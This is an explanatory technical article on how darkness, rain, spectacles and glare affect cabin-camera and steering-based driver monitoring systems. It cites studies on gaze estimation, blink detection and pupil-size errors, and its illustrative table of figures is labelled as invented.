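# Driver monitoring in darkness and rain: how poor visibility affects estimates of driver state

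## What does a driver monitoring system measure, and how can darkness or rain mislead it?

A driver monitoring system (DMS) uses in-vehicle sensors and software to estimate a driver's attention, alertness or ability to take control. Volvo began selling an early version in 2007, which used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane. Mercedes-Benz followed in 2009 with a system that analysed steering movements, and since about 2018 carmakers have added infrared cameras aimed at the driver's face. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) give this history in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for a British government agency. Suppliers and fleet operators told them that the camera systems had improved greatly in two or three years, including in difficult light.

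These sensors measure eyelids, pupils, head angles, steering and distances to lane markings, and software infers attention and sleepiness from those measurements. Darkness and rain can disrupt that inference at several points. Rain can hide the lane markings that a forward-facing camera tracks. Because it falls outside the cabin, it affects the driver-facing camera behind the steering wheel mostly indirectly, through dimmer light, moving reflections, or a driver who leans forward to see.

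### From sensor to warning

*Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) divides driver monitoring into two steps, characterising the driver's state and deciding what safety action to take. Halin's doctoral defence, *Understanding the Interplay between the Driver, the Vehicle, and the Environment* (2026), divides the first step into three. A sensor acquires data, an algorithm extracts the value of an indicator (a measurable quantity, such as blink rate, with a known link to some state), and another algorithm converts that value into a level of the state.

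To detect drowsiness, a camera records the driver's face, and software locates the eyelids in each image and measures the gap between them. From these measurements, the software calculates PERCLOS, the percentage of time over a set period that the eyes are mostly closed. If PERCLOS exceeds a threshold, the software classifies the driver as drowsy and a chime sounds.

To detect distraction, the software estimates where the driver is looking, assigns that direction to a zone such as the road ahead or the centre screen, and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. *Development of a Direct Driver Status Monitoring Assessment Scheme* (Grover and Avery) describes the timings behind the tests of Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety-rating programme. One long glance away counts as distraction after three seconds. Under an example rule for repeated short glances, the driver counts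 as distracted after looking away for a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and the count resets once the driver looks ahead for more than two seconds. The research algorithm AttenD, which Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher (2021) extend in *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm*, instead uses a time buffer that drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks ahead. AttenD classifies the driver as distracted when the buffer is empty.

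Inferring a driver's state from measurements is the step that deserves the most suspicion. An indicator, as Halin defines it, never uniquely and fully describes a state, and sometimes it suggests the wrong one. In Halin's simulator study of 29 drivers, the drivers drifted less within the lane while doing mental arithmetic. A system that treated steady lane-keeping as a sign of attention would have rated the distracted drivers as more attentive. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) notes that high workload and reduced readiness can occur without any distinctive visible sign, which may leave a system with nothing to measure.

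### Direct and indirect monitoring

Direct monitoring observes the driver's face, eyes or body. Indirect monitoring infers the driver's state from steering, lane position and other vehicle data. (The American Automobile Association uses a narrower definition in AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), where indirect systems rely on steering-wheel input alone.)

Camera-based systems alert distracted drivers much sooner than steering-based ones. In tests reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, AAA's engineers drove on a California highway with their hands off the wheel while staring into their laps or at the centre console. Camera-based systems from Cadillac and Subaru alerted them after four to eight seconds, while steering-based systems from Tesla and Hyundai took 38 to 79 seconds. The cars are now several years old, but the reason for the gap still holds. Grover and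 Avery point out that indirect monitoring needs a history of deteriorating control. Fatigue builds up slowly enough to produce one, but a glance at a phone ends before any pattern forms.

Deans and colleagues report that side winds and bumpy roads can disturb steering and lane-position measures, while glasses, facial hair and posture can interfere with cameras. Mercedes-Benz anticipated some of these problems. Its 2009 system used more than 70 parameters besides steering, including crosswinds and road smoothness. According to Transport Canada, some indirect systems determine a driver's habits during the first few minutes of every trip and issue an alert when the driving changes. If heavy rain starts half an hour into a dry trip, the driver will change speed and steering for good reason. That change could look like fatigue unless the software also accounts for the rain.

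### What the driver is supposed to be doing

Whether a reading indicates a problem depends on how much of the driving the car does. In partial automation, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering society SAE International, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In conditional automation, Level 3, the driver may look away but must resume control when the system issues a takeover request. Watching a film is therefore a dangerous lapse at Level 2 but permitted at Level 3. There, the monitor has to establish that the driver is in the seat, awake and responsive, and so able to take over within a set time. Deans and colleagues give ten seconds as an example.

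Automation also removes signals. When the car steers itself, its position in the lane reveals little about the driver. Halin and colleagues make the same point in their 2021 survey about speed under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe gap to the car in front. They add that measures taken from the driver remain reliable, which is true in the sense that the car does not produce them. But the monitor then relies on the driver's eyes and face, and darkness affects those measures most.

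Readiness is hard to infer even from a perfect view of the driver, because it depends partly on what the driver is about to face. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers in a simulator took over from automation before either a pedestrian or a crash scene, with or without a distracting mental task. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the task did, with pedestrians leading to longer and more variable manoeuvres. The experiment did not vary the weather, but a wet, dark road is also part of what the driver is about to face.

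### Three effects on one drive

Darkness and rain are confounds, which are conditions that make a signal misleading about the driver's state by changing either the signal alone or both the signal and the state. Night, for example, can alter what a camera records and also make the driver sleepy.

Cruise control is a measured example of the same problem. In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) used an infrared camera to record the gaze of 29 simulator drivers, who could switch adaptive cruise control on and off. The indicator was the percentage of gaze points within a box, 20 degrees wide and 15 high, around each driver's most frequent gaze direction. Mental arithmetic lowered the average from 76.1% to 73.3%. The average was higher with cruise control on (75.8%) than off (71.9%), a larger difference than the one distraction made. In light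 traffic, distracted drivers with cruise control on averaged 74.9%, and undistracted drivers with it off averaged 73.3%, so a fixed cut-off would tend to judge the undistracted drivers as more distracted. Individual drivers varied far more than these averages did, and they chose when to use cruise control, perhaps on the easier stretches. The simulated roads were in clear daylight.

Darkness and rain add further complications. Suppose, for example, that an alert driver is on a wet motorway at night in a car with a driver-facing camera.

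This driver checks the speedometer more often than on a dry day. This is a behaviour effect, a change in what an attentive, alert driver does. In *Weather-Dependent Variations in Driver Gaze Behavior*, Farhani, Rahman and Charlebois (2025) recorded one experienced commuter on the same Canadian road in sun and in rain, and found more frequent glances at the dashboard in the rain. Two drives by one person only make the example plausible. How much the extra glances matter depends on how the software classifies them. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rule for Level 2 systems, the dashboard does not count as an area relevant to driving, so a careful look at the speedometer adds to the time counted as looking away from the road.

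The camera also measures this driver less accurately, and a change in measurement accuracy is called a sensor effect. Cabin cameras supply their own near-infrared light, so they can work in darkness, but a reflection on a pair of glasses can still shift the estimated direction of gaze. Small errors of this kind can have large effects, as Grover and Avery's example rule for short glances illustrates with invented timings. The driver looks at the speedometer for one second in every five and at the road for the other four. Each four-second look ahead resets the system's count of time spent looking away, so it gives no warning. If the software wrongly places two half-second pieces of each look ahead on the dashboard, the remaining stretches on the road last only a second and a half, which is too short to reset the count. The count then grows by two seconds in every five and reaches the ten-second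 limit after 25 seconds. The system classifies an alert driver as distracted even though the camera was right 80% of the time.

Finally, the road requires more of the driver's attention than it would on a dry day. This is a demand effect, a change in how much attention or skill the road requires. The camera may be accurate and the driver may behave exactly as usual, yet the same reading no longer means the same thing. In *On the Difference Between Necessary and Unnecessary Glances*, Kircher, Kujala and Ahlström (2020) gave experienced drivers on a Swedish motorway glasses that blocked their view at the press of a switch. With a safety driver alongside, the drivers were asked to drive blind as often as they safely could. The length of the blind periods varied substantially with the manoeuvre and the distance to other traffic. The study did not test rain or darkness, but if spare attention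 varies that much on one stretch of motorway, a three-second limit is unlikely to be equally safe in every weather. Kircher and colleagues also criticise published distraction algorithms for largely ignoring the driving situation.

In this example, the speedometer glances and the measurement errors make a good driver look worse, which is a reason for a more lenient threshold on wet nights, but the extra demand on the driver is a reason for a stricter one. No single adjustment of the threshold can address both problems, and software that adapts to the situation can get it wrong too. In their extended AttenD, Ahlström and colleagues assume that a driver needs the speedometer less at reduced speed. This seems reasonable in general, but the driver on the wet motorway may well have slowed down and be checking it more.

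### Missing readings, wrong readings and the errors that follow

When a camera cannot find the driver's eyes, the software can detect that the reading is missing and respond. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, becomes unavailable if its camera cannot capture the driver's eyes, according to the manual that Deans and colleagues cite. The UN rule for Level 2 lets a system use head posture instead when it cannot determine gaze. Grover and Avery's scheme requires the system to send the driver a message within ten seconds if, for example, very dark sunglasses or a face mask have degraded its performance.

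A wrong reading reported with high confidence triggers none of these safeguards. If the software mistakes a reflection for a pupil, it still outputs a gaze direction, and every later step uses that direction as if it were valid. A camera that often stops giving readings on wet nights could therefore be safer than one that always gives a reading.

Either kind of reading can lead to one of two errors. A false alarm is a warning to a driver who is attentive and awake. A missed impairment is a failure to warn a driver who is distracted, drowsy or unable to take over. When a reading is missing, the outcome depends on the default the designers chose. Software that keeps its last estimate of "attentive" may miss an impairment, while software that treats every gap as inattention produces false alarms.

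Misses are the more obvious danger, but false alarms also reduce safety. Grover and Avery warn that drivers who receive alerts they consider unjustified lose confidence in the system and eventually switch it off. Repeated false alarms on wet nights could therefore leave a driver unprotected in good visibility too.

### How a good average hides a bad night

Most driving is not on wet roads at night, so a driver monitoring system (DMS) can fail in those conditions and still score well overall. Suppose testers check a DMS at 10,000 moments of driving and know independently whether the driver was impaired at each one.

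*Illustration only: all figures in this table are invented.*

| Condition | Moments tested | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 7,000 | 6,860 | 98% |
| Dry, night | 2,000 | 1,920 | 96% |
| Wet, day | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Wet, night | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All driving | 10,000 | 9,680 | 96.8% |

The overall accuracy looks excellent, and it would rise only slightly, to 97.3%, if engineers raised accuracy on wet nights from 70% to 95%.

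The separate accuracy figure for wet nights still combines two types of error, misses and false alarms. Suppose the driver was impaired at 20 of those 200 moments, and the system's 60 errors were 12 misses and 48 false alarms. The system then caught 8 of the 20 impairments, and only 8 of its 56 warnings were justified. Its accuracy was 70%, while a device that never warned anyone would be correct at 180 of the 200 moments, or 90%, without detecting any impairment. An evaluation therefore needs to report misses and false alarms separately for each condition.

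Test results can look even better if testers leave out every moment when the camera returned nothing, because this removes the hardest cases from the worst conditions. Researchers often have good reasons for such exclusions. Kircher and colleagues, for example, excluded drivers who wore glasses because glasses had interfered with their eye tracker. But a production car has to work for any driver. The older literature also does little to fill in the bottom rows of such a table. Of the 56 reviews of driver monitoring that the 2021 survey examined, only six considered surroundings such as weather, road type or traffic.

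## How well can a cabin camera see a driver's face and eyes at night?

A cabin camera with its own infrared light can find a driver's face and eyes almost as often at night as by day. Working out where the driver is looking is harder, and there is much less evidence that cameras do it accurately in the dark. Glasses and stray light also cause errors that a stronger infrared lamp does not fix and can make worse.

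### From the infrared lamp to the gaze estimate

An ordinary colour camera depends on light already in the cabin. At night, so little reaches each pixel that random noise hides the contrast between eyelid, iris and skin. In *InSight* (2020), Janveja, Nambi and colleagues tried to monitor drivers at night with a smartphone on the windscreen. A standard face detector found a face in only 98 of 1,000 colour images taken in low light (9.8%, which the paper misprints as under 1%). The researchers report the same count for images they had brightened first.

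This problem occurs on every unlit road if a car's cabin camera has no infrared lamp. The car's designers can rely on streetlights, use steering input instead of the camera, or switch the monitoring off. Janveja and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most high-end cars with driver assistance already used infrared cameras, so the problem probably affects mainly cheaper, older and retrofitted systems.

Most cabin cameras light the driver's face with near-infrared (NIR) LEDs at 850 or 940 nanometres, just beyond human vision. Silicon image sensors respond more strongly at 850, so a lamp of the same power gives a brighter picture, but some people notice a faint red glow. Light at 940 is invisible, but the sensor captures less of it, so the camera needs a stronger lamp or a longer exposure. Sunlight interferes less with a 940-nanometre lamp by day, because water vapour in the atmosphere absorbs much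 of the sunlight near that wavelength.

A filter in front of the sensor blocks most light outside the infrared lamp's wavelength, including much of the flicker from signs and streetlights. It cannot block light from other sources at that wavelength. Sunlight and halogen headlights contain plenty of this light, while white LED headlights contain very little, so the glare from an oncoming car should depend partly on its type of headlight.

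A longer exposure collects more light but increases motion blur. If a rough road moves the driver's head at 20 centimetres per second, a ten-millisecond exposure smears the image by two millimetres, a sizeable part of the pupil's width. A one-millisecond exposure reduces the smear to 0.2 millimetres but collects a tenth of the light. Designers can compensate by pulsing the lamp brightly during each short exposure, within limits set by heat and eye safety.

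Once the camera has an image, software finds the face and places landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Janveja and colleagues used 68 landmarks, six of them around each eye, and calculated how open the eye was from the ratio of its height to its width:

eye aspect ratio = (h₁ + h₂) / 2w

Here h₁ and h₂ are the distances between the upper and lower lids at two points, and w is the distance between the corners of the eye. The ratio falls close to zero when the eye closes.

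The last step is gaze estimation. The older method uses geometry to calculate gaze from the pupil's position relative to the lamp's reflection on the cornea, which changes as the eye turns. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes this method as accurate in theory but hard to deploy widely, because it needs dedicated hardware and a calibration for each driver. The pupil also widens in the dark, which can shift the estimate. Newer methods train a neural network to infer gaze directly from images of the face or eyes.

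Sharma and Chakraborty (2023) report in *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* that most systems with a camera on the dashboard or windscreen estimate which zone the driver is looking at, rather than the direction of gaze in degrees. They explain that these cameras are usually less accurate than head-worn eye trackers because they capture less detail of the pupil and cornea and because drivers change posture.

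### What infrared light solves

*A Vision Based System for Monitoring the Loss of Attention in Automotive Drivers* (Dasgupta, George and colleagues, 2015) describes an early road test of a camera mounted behind the steering wheel, with 24 infrared LEDs that switched on automatically in the dark. The researchers tested the system on 20 men aged 25 to 40 and checked the software's output against recordings they had labelled by hand.

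| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Face found, driver looking straight ahead | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Eyes found, driver looking straight ahead | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Face found, head turned | 95% | 94.5% |
| Eyes found, head turned | 94% | 94.2% |
| Eyes correctly classified as open or closed | 97% | 98% |
| Approximate error in PERCLOS | 4.5% | 4.9% |

Darkness lowered detection by at most half a percentage point, while turning the head lowered it by about three or four points. The day and night results are not fully comparable, because the day test included a rough road and the night test took place only on a highway. Dasgupta and colleagues also excluded drivers who wore glasses, and they did not estimate gaze.

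One team's software needed a separate method for finding eyes at night. The daytime method found only 80% of the eyes in infrared images, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Their night method found 98%, with a false-positive rate of 2%. An infrared lamp is therefore not enough if the software was developed on daylight images.

The night averages also don't show when the failures happened. Dasgupta and colleagues mention a few malfunctions caused by streetlights and other vehicles' lights. Their software processed 9.5 images a second, so missing the eyes in 2.9% of images would mean about 17 misses a minute. These would hardly matter if they were spread evenly, but if they all came together as a lorry passed, the system would lose track of the driver's eyes for nearly two seconds.

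Janveja and colleagues tested a cheaper version of the same idea five years later. They attached two infrared LEDs to a phone whose built-in filter let some infrared light through. Fifteen drivers took part, some in a basement car park, some on roads between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., and some in both. A standard face detector found the faces in all 100 daylight colour images and all 100 images from a dedicated infrared camera, but in only 12 of 100 infrared images from the phone. After the researchers retrained the detector on the phone's images, it still missed about 21% of faces when tested on a driver it had not been trained on, although it rarely reported a face that was not there.

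The retrained system caught 83% of blinks, and 87% of the blinks it reported were real. It distinguished between looking left, straight ahead and right with accuracies of 96%, 98% and 87%. It judged gaze by the direction of the head, so a driver who lowered only their eyes to a phone would count as looking straight ahead. These figures come from the basement, where the light near the driver's face was 30 to 40 lux, similar to a dim living room and far brighter than an unlit road. On real roads, the researchers left out the bulky infrared camera that had supplied the correct answers, so they had little to check the results against.

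The landmark errors may explain why blinks were harder to detect than faces. For a new driver, the errors averaged 7% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. That distance is roughly nine centimetres in an adult, so the average error was about six millimetres, while an open eye is only about ten millimetres high. The eyelid landmarks may have been more accurate than this average, which includes the jawline, and an error that shifts both lids together does not change the measured opening. But the paper's limit for an acceptable error is 15%, which is more than the height of the eye, so meeting it is weak evidence that a system can tell whether an eye is half closed.

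### Spectacles and glare

Rangesh, Zhang and Trivedi (2020), in *Gaze Preserving CycleGANs for Eyeglass Removal & Persistent Gaze Estimation*, compared the effects of darkness and spectacles on gaze estimation. They placed an infrared camera next to the rear-view mirror and recorded 13 people by day and at night, with and without spectacles. Participants held their gaze on one of seven zones while moving their heads. The zones included the road, the speedometer and the mirrors, and one zone covered both closed eyes and looking at the lap. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on different subsets of the images.

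*Share of images assigned to the correct zone:*

| Training images | Day, no spectacles | Night, no spectacles | Day, spectacles | Night, spectacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no spectacles | 81.1% | 62.5% | 45.5% | 11.1% |
| All four conditions | 81.7% | 83.3% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

A classifier trained only on daytime images without glasses did worse than chance (about 14%) on night images with glasses. When it was trained on both day and night images, with and without glasses, darkness no longer lowered its accuracy. Glasses still lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points by day and 17 at night.

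Rangesh and colleagues conclude that infrared images, with suitable processing and training, effectively solve the lighting problem. The data don't fully support this, because every figure in this table comes from one person, who was excluded from the training set. The small advantage at night could easily disappear with someone else. The loss from glasses is much larger and has an obvious physical cause, so it is more likely to occur with other people, though not necessarily to the same degree.

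Glasses can make a driver's eyes hard to see at night, partly because light from the infrared lamp reflects off the lenses. The reflection can cover the pupil or resemble the reflection on the cornea that geometric gaze-estimation methods rely on. A stronger lamp makes the reflection brighter too. Moving the lamp away from the camera can shift the reflection off the eye, but only for some head positions. Some dark sunglasses let near-infrared light through and others block it, so a camera may record the eyes clearly through one pair and not at all through another that looks the same to a person.

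Direct sunlight can saturate a camera's sensor and hide the driver's face. In a road test by Dasgupta and colleagues, midday sun shone straight into the lens and the facial features disappeared from the image. They solved this by fitting a better sensor. A low sun over a wet road might have the same effect. An infrared lamp helps in darkness, but it cannot restore detail in a saturated image.

Even the best classifier that Rangesh and colleagues built confused neighbouring zones, such as the road and the speedometer, which can cause errors in the distraction timers described earlier. It also could not always distinguish looking down from closed eyes, so a driver who looks down can seem drowsy.

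### Does a better-looking image give a better gaze estimate?

Engineers can try to repair a poor image before estimating gaze from it, either by increasing its contrast or by using a neural network to generate a cleaner version. But a generated eye can look sharp and realistic and still point in the wrong direction.

Rangesh and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to add spectacles to pictures of eyes and to remove them. In a GAN, one network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones, which makes the generated images more convincing. To the standard method they added a penalty for changing the image features that a gaze classifier relies on, applied after the network had added spectacles to a bare face and removed them again.

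An ordinary classifier trained on all the images chose the correct zone 76.8% of the time for four new people, with day and night combined. Digitally removing the spectacles first lowered this to 73.9%. Rangesh and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifier that processed the removal network's output, which they had trained only on images without spectacles. Retraining it with the generated images included raised accuracy to 81.2%, compared with 78.2% for a version without the gaze penalty. The network also failed when thick frames and glare hid most of the eye.

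*Gaze in the Dark* (Kim and Jeong, 2020) reported a smaller benefit from brightening dark images. Kim and Jeong took webcam pictures of 15 laptop users, darkened them with software and measured the error in estimated gaze, which rose from 5.8 degrees in the original images to 10.6 in the darkest set. On a dashboard 70 centimetres away, an error of 10.6 degrees moves the estimated point of gaze by about 13 centimetres, which could be enough to confuse the speedometer with the centre screen. Brightening the darkest images with a GAN made the eyes look much clearer but reduced the error only to 9.6 degrees, removing about a fifth of the error that darkening had added. In two less dark sets, it removed about a ninth.

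These were colour images of people who were not driving, and darkening a picture with software does not reproduce the noise of a real night image, so the exact figures may not apply to a car. The underlying limit still applies, because software can only estimate detail that the sensor never recorded.

Janveja and colleagues trained a GAN to turn dark colour images into imitations of thermal images, which record body heat. The method failed below 10 lux. Between 15 and 20 lux, the error in locating facial landmarks was 20% of the distance between the eyes, above their limit of 15%. It fell to 12% at 40 to 60 lux. They could not measure blinks because the eye region was too noisy. The method identified the direction of the head correctly in 74% to 83% of cases, which was less accurate than lighting the face with LEDs that cost less than five dollars each.

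In *Comparison of Histogram Equalization and Multi-Scale Retinex Methods*, Subowo, Andono and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of increasing contrast in infrared images. They applied each to 4,272 frames from DROZY, a set of infrared videos of 14 people, and ran the same face detector on the results. Adjusting contrast separately in small regions of the image worked best, and the detector found faces in 98.1% of frames. Stretching the contrast of the whole image at once washed out the faces, and the detector found them in only 27.8% of frames. The method that scored highest for visible detail reached only 75.6%, so more visible detail did not always make faces easier to detect.

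The wrong enhancement can clearly do harm, but it is less clear whether a suitable one helps, because Subowo and colleagues did not run the face detector on the unprocessed frames. They also did not measure gaze.

Synthetic training data is another possible remedy, because it lets engineers train software on conditions that are hard to record. In *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation*, Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make computer-generated cabin scenes resemble real infrared pictures. They then trained networks to label every pixel as, for example, a seat belt or a person. Networks trained only on synthetic images usually do worse on real ones, and the method closed up to 28.4% of that gap for cabin images, so most of it remained. The method was also tested on labelling objects, and a network that labels a pair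 of glasses correctly may still not locate the pupil behind them accurately enough to estimate gaze.

### What recent studies measure

Most of the gaze and blink results above come from 2020 or earlier, and today's cameras are probably better. Suppliers told Deans and colleagues that the cameras had improved. Independent measurements of the improvement at night are harder to find, even in studies that recorded drivers in the dark.

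John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, in *DashGaze* (2025), recorded 28 drivers on Indian roads, by day and at night, with a phone used as a dashcam. Their network estimated gaze with an average error of 8.5 degrees, compared with 36 to 38 degrees for two general-purpose gaze estimators. *DashGaze* thus demonstrates the value of training on real driving, but it gives separate day and night errors only in a bar chart, without figures. The study also used a colour camera with no infrared lamp, so it cannot show how accurate an infrared camera is in the dark.

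*Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) describes training data with night scenes, reflections and sudden changes of light. But for its road trials, it reports only the software's speed and a qualitative judgement of its stability, neither of which measures how accurately the system detects where the driver is looking.

The available infrared datasets also contain few people. MRL Eye has about 85,000 infrared images of eyes from only 37 participants, according to *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a study of software that classifies eyes as open or closed. That is about 2,300 images per person. Many images of the same eyes help a network classify eyes seen from different angles, but they add little variety in eye shape or spectacles.

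Recording more people in a simulator would only partly help. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) notes that simulator data usually lacks or underrepresents reflections from sunglasses, glare on the face and poor light. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (November 2026) says the reliability of newer gaze methods in real driving has not been studied enough.

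None of these recent studies reports the accuracy of infrared gaze estimates separately for light and darkness. The most direct comparison described here is still the one from 2020, which used data from only one person.

### How rain could reach a camera inside the car

Rain affects the driver-facing camera mostly indirectly, and none of the studies above measured that effect with real rain. The closest is *DAOS* (2026), a dataset of actions in a mock-up car cabin, which includes simulated rainy lighting. A curtain and LED lamps created the lighting conditions, so the dataset may reproduce the dimness of a rainy day, but not water on the glass or the driver.

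| Route | Likely effect on the image | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dim daylight | Less light on the face, which an infrared lamp can replace | Small losses at night for Dasgupta and colleagues; rain not examined |
| Moving shadows from wipers and water on the glass | Brightness that changes across the face from one image to the next | Rapid lighting changes in the training data of *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition*, without separate accuracy figures; rain not examined |
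| Headlights scattered by wet glass | Many small moving highlights instead of one | Some failures near headlights for Dasgupta and colleagues; wet glass not examined |
| Misted or wet spectacles | Blurred eyelids and pupils, and scattered light from the lamp | Large losses with spectacles for Rangesh and colleagues; mist and water not examined |
| Hoods and wet hats | A shaded or partly hidden face | Hats in the same training data as for moving shadows, without separate accuracy figures; hoods not examined |

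Dim daylight is probably the least serious of these, because an infrared camera that works at night should also work under a dark sky. Misted spectacles are more worrying, because spectacles caused the largest loss that Rangesh and colleagues measured, and mist adds blur and may scatter the lamp's light over the whole eye.

Mist is also most likely at the start of a trip, when a wet driver has just got into a cold car. Some software uses those first minutes to learn what the driver's open eyes look like. Janveja and colleagues tried this and found that 74% of the blinks reported were real when the blink threshold was fixed at the start of the drive, compared with 87% when it kept adjusting. They blame changes in expression, gaze and seating position during the drive. Misted spectacles during calibration could add another error, and with a fixed threshold that error would last long after the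 lenses had cleared.

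## How does darkness change eye-based signs of attention and drowsiness?

Eyes change in the dark, so even a sharp infrared image of them can be misleading. The pupils widen, which can shift the estimated direction of gaze by a degree or more and can hide the much smaller widening that comes with mental effort. Drivers squint at headlights, which brings their eyelids closer to the position that the software classifies as closed. They also tend to be sleepier at night, so a high drowsiness score may come from real sleepiness, measurement error or both.

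### How a camera computes gaze from the pupil

The geometric method of gaze estimation compares the pupil's position with the infrared lamp's reflection on the cornea, the clear curved front of the eye. Guestrin and Eizenman (2006), in *General Theory of Remote Gaze Estimation*, treat the cornea as part of a sphere that acts as a convex mirror. When the lamp is close to the camera, its reflection appears almost in line with the sphere's centre. The pupil lies about four millimetres in front of that centre, so when the eye turns, the pupil moves further across the image than the reflection. The software uses the gap between them to calculate how far the eye has turned.

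The eye's optical axis runs through the two centres, but people do not look exactly along it. The fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, usually sits four or five degrees to one side of that axis and about 1.5 degrees below it. Calibration corrects for this by having the person look at known points. Guestrin and Eizenman show that one camera and one lamp are enough only if the head stays still or the system has another way to locate the eye. Adding a second lamp removes that restriction.

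Their own system, with one camera and two lamps, had a typical gaze error below 0.9 degrees when tested on four people at a computer screen. It left little room for mistakes in locating the pupil because, by their figures, a one-degree change in gaze altered the gap between the pupil and the reflection by only about two-thirds of a pixel.

### Why a widening pupil looks like a turning eye

The geometric method assumes that the pupil's centre stays fixed within the eye. But the iris does not open evenly on all sides, so the pupil's centre can move sideways as the pupil widens, while the reflection stays where it was. In the image, this looks the same as a small turn of the eye.

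The size of the false turn depends on the distance between the pupil's centre and the centre of the cornea's curvature. Guestrin and Eizenman suggest 4.2 millimetres as a starting value, according to Fischer, van der Merwe and Vandenheever (2023), in *The Influence of Eye Model Parameter Variations on Simulated Eye-Tracking Outcomes*. If the pupil's centre shifts by 0.1 millimetres, then:

false turn = arcsin(0.1 / 4.2) ≈ 1.4 degrees

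Rateaux, Vienne‐Jumeau and colleagues (2025), in *Fluctuations in angle lambda with the pupil diameter*, photographed the right eyes of 70 young adults in bright light and in near darkness. In near darkness, the average pupil widened from 3.08 to 5.57 millimetres, and its average offset from the middle of the cornea fell from 0.193 to 0.131 millimetres. That 0.062-millimetre difference would appear as a gaze error of about 0.8 degrees. The shift varied a lot between people. The published spreads imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 millimetres, although some of this is presumably measurement error. The average shift can also differ between groups. In *Effects of brimonidine tartrate 0.2 and 0.15% ophthalmic solution*, a study of eye drops, the pupil's average horizontal position before treatment differed between bright light and darkness by 0.08 millimetres in one group and 0.01 in the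 other.

In *The effect of pupil size on data quality in head-mounted eye trackers*, Salari, Niehorster and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting gaze error by asking 24 people to keep looking at a central target while the screen behind it changed between white and black. The average pupil widened from 2.88 to 5.05 millimetres, and every eye tracker recorded a shift in gaze.

| Eye tracker | Average false shift in gaze |
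|---|---|
| Pupil Neon (glasses, neural network) | 0.94° |
| EyeLink 1000 Plus (desktop) | 0.95° |
| Tobii Pro Glasses 2 (six people only) | 1.49° |
| SMI ETG 2w (glasses) | 1.81° |
| Pupil Core (glasses) | 3.46° |

The Pupil Neon result matters for newer cabin systems because the glasses use a neural network that estimates gaze from the whole eye image and, as far as Salari and colleagues know, never explicitly locates the pupil. The Neon still made the error, though it was smaller than in the other glasses. Salari and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that ruled out real eye movements as the cause. Gaze measured by a camera shifted by more than two degrees while a coil worn on the eye showed that the eye was still.

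None of these devices is a cabin camera, and the camera's position affects the error. In *The pupil-size artefact (PSA) across time, viewing direction, and different eye trackers* (2021), Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues estimated the error for four people looking straight at the camera. It ranged from 0.055 to 0.674 degrees per millimetre of pupil widening, or 0.14 to 1.7 degrees for 2.5 millimetres. The error changed when people looked away from the camera's axis. The researchers' simulation of the cornea's optics produced an effect 10 to 40 times too small to explain this. A camera behind the steering wheel or beside the mirror views the eyes at an angle that changes with every glance, so the error in a car is hard to predict from these results.

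Averaging the gaze estimates from both eyes should reduce horizontal errors more than vertical ones. Hooge and colleagues found that, with centrally placed cameras, the horizontal errors in the left and right eyes roughly mirrored each other, so averaging would largely cancel them. In the two people whose vertical errors they plotted, those errors were similar in both eyes, so averaging would not remove them. This is a problem for driver monitoring because the difference between looking at the road and looking at the speedometer is mostly vertical.

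### Which glances could the software misplace?

On a dashboard 70 centimetres away, an error of 1.4 degrees moves the estimated point of gaze by 1.7 centimetres, and an error of 3.46 degrees moves it by 4.2 centimetres. Errors of this size matter near the edges of zones, where the software might confuse the road just above the bonnet with the top of the instrument panel, or a phone held against the steering wheel with the instruments behind it. They would not make it mistake a look at the middle of the road for a look at the centre screen.

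These pupil errors are small compared with the 8.5-degree average error in *DashGaze*, but they persist while the light stays the same. Averaging over a long glance therefore doesn't remove them, as it does the part of ordinary gaze error that varies randomly from image to image. On an unlit lane, the system could repeatedly mistake a driver's looks at the near edge of the road for looks at the dashboard, and the distraction timer might never reset.

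The error also changes with the light. *Smaller Is Better* (Drewes, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pupil can start responding to a change in light within 130 to 500 milliseconds. When an oncoming car's headlights reach the driver, the pupils narrow and the estimated gaze can drift even if the driver keeps looking at the same point.

Engineers can correct much of this error. According to Hooge and colleagues, Drewes and colleagues removed up to 74% of it by calibrating people under different lighting. When Hooge and colleagues retested eight people a year later, the error was similar in seven of them, so a car could in principle learn a correction for each regular driver. *Eye tracker calibration* reports that even in careful laboratory work, changes in pupil size added up to half a degree of error during calibration and validation, and that a correction based on pupil size reduced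 it substantially.

A simpler option is to measure gaze relative to the driver's most frequent gaze direction on that drive, as Halin and colleagues did with their box. This removes the constant part of the error, but not the part that changes between a lit street and an unlit road. A car that keeps its daytime calibration at night corrects neither part. Salari and colleagues note that eye trackers usually perform best in light similar to that used for calibration.

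### Can pupil size reveal mental effort at night?

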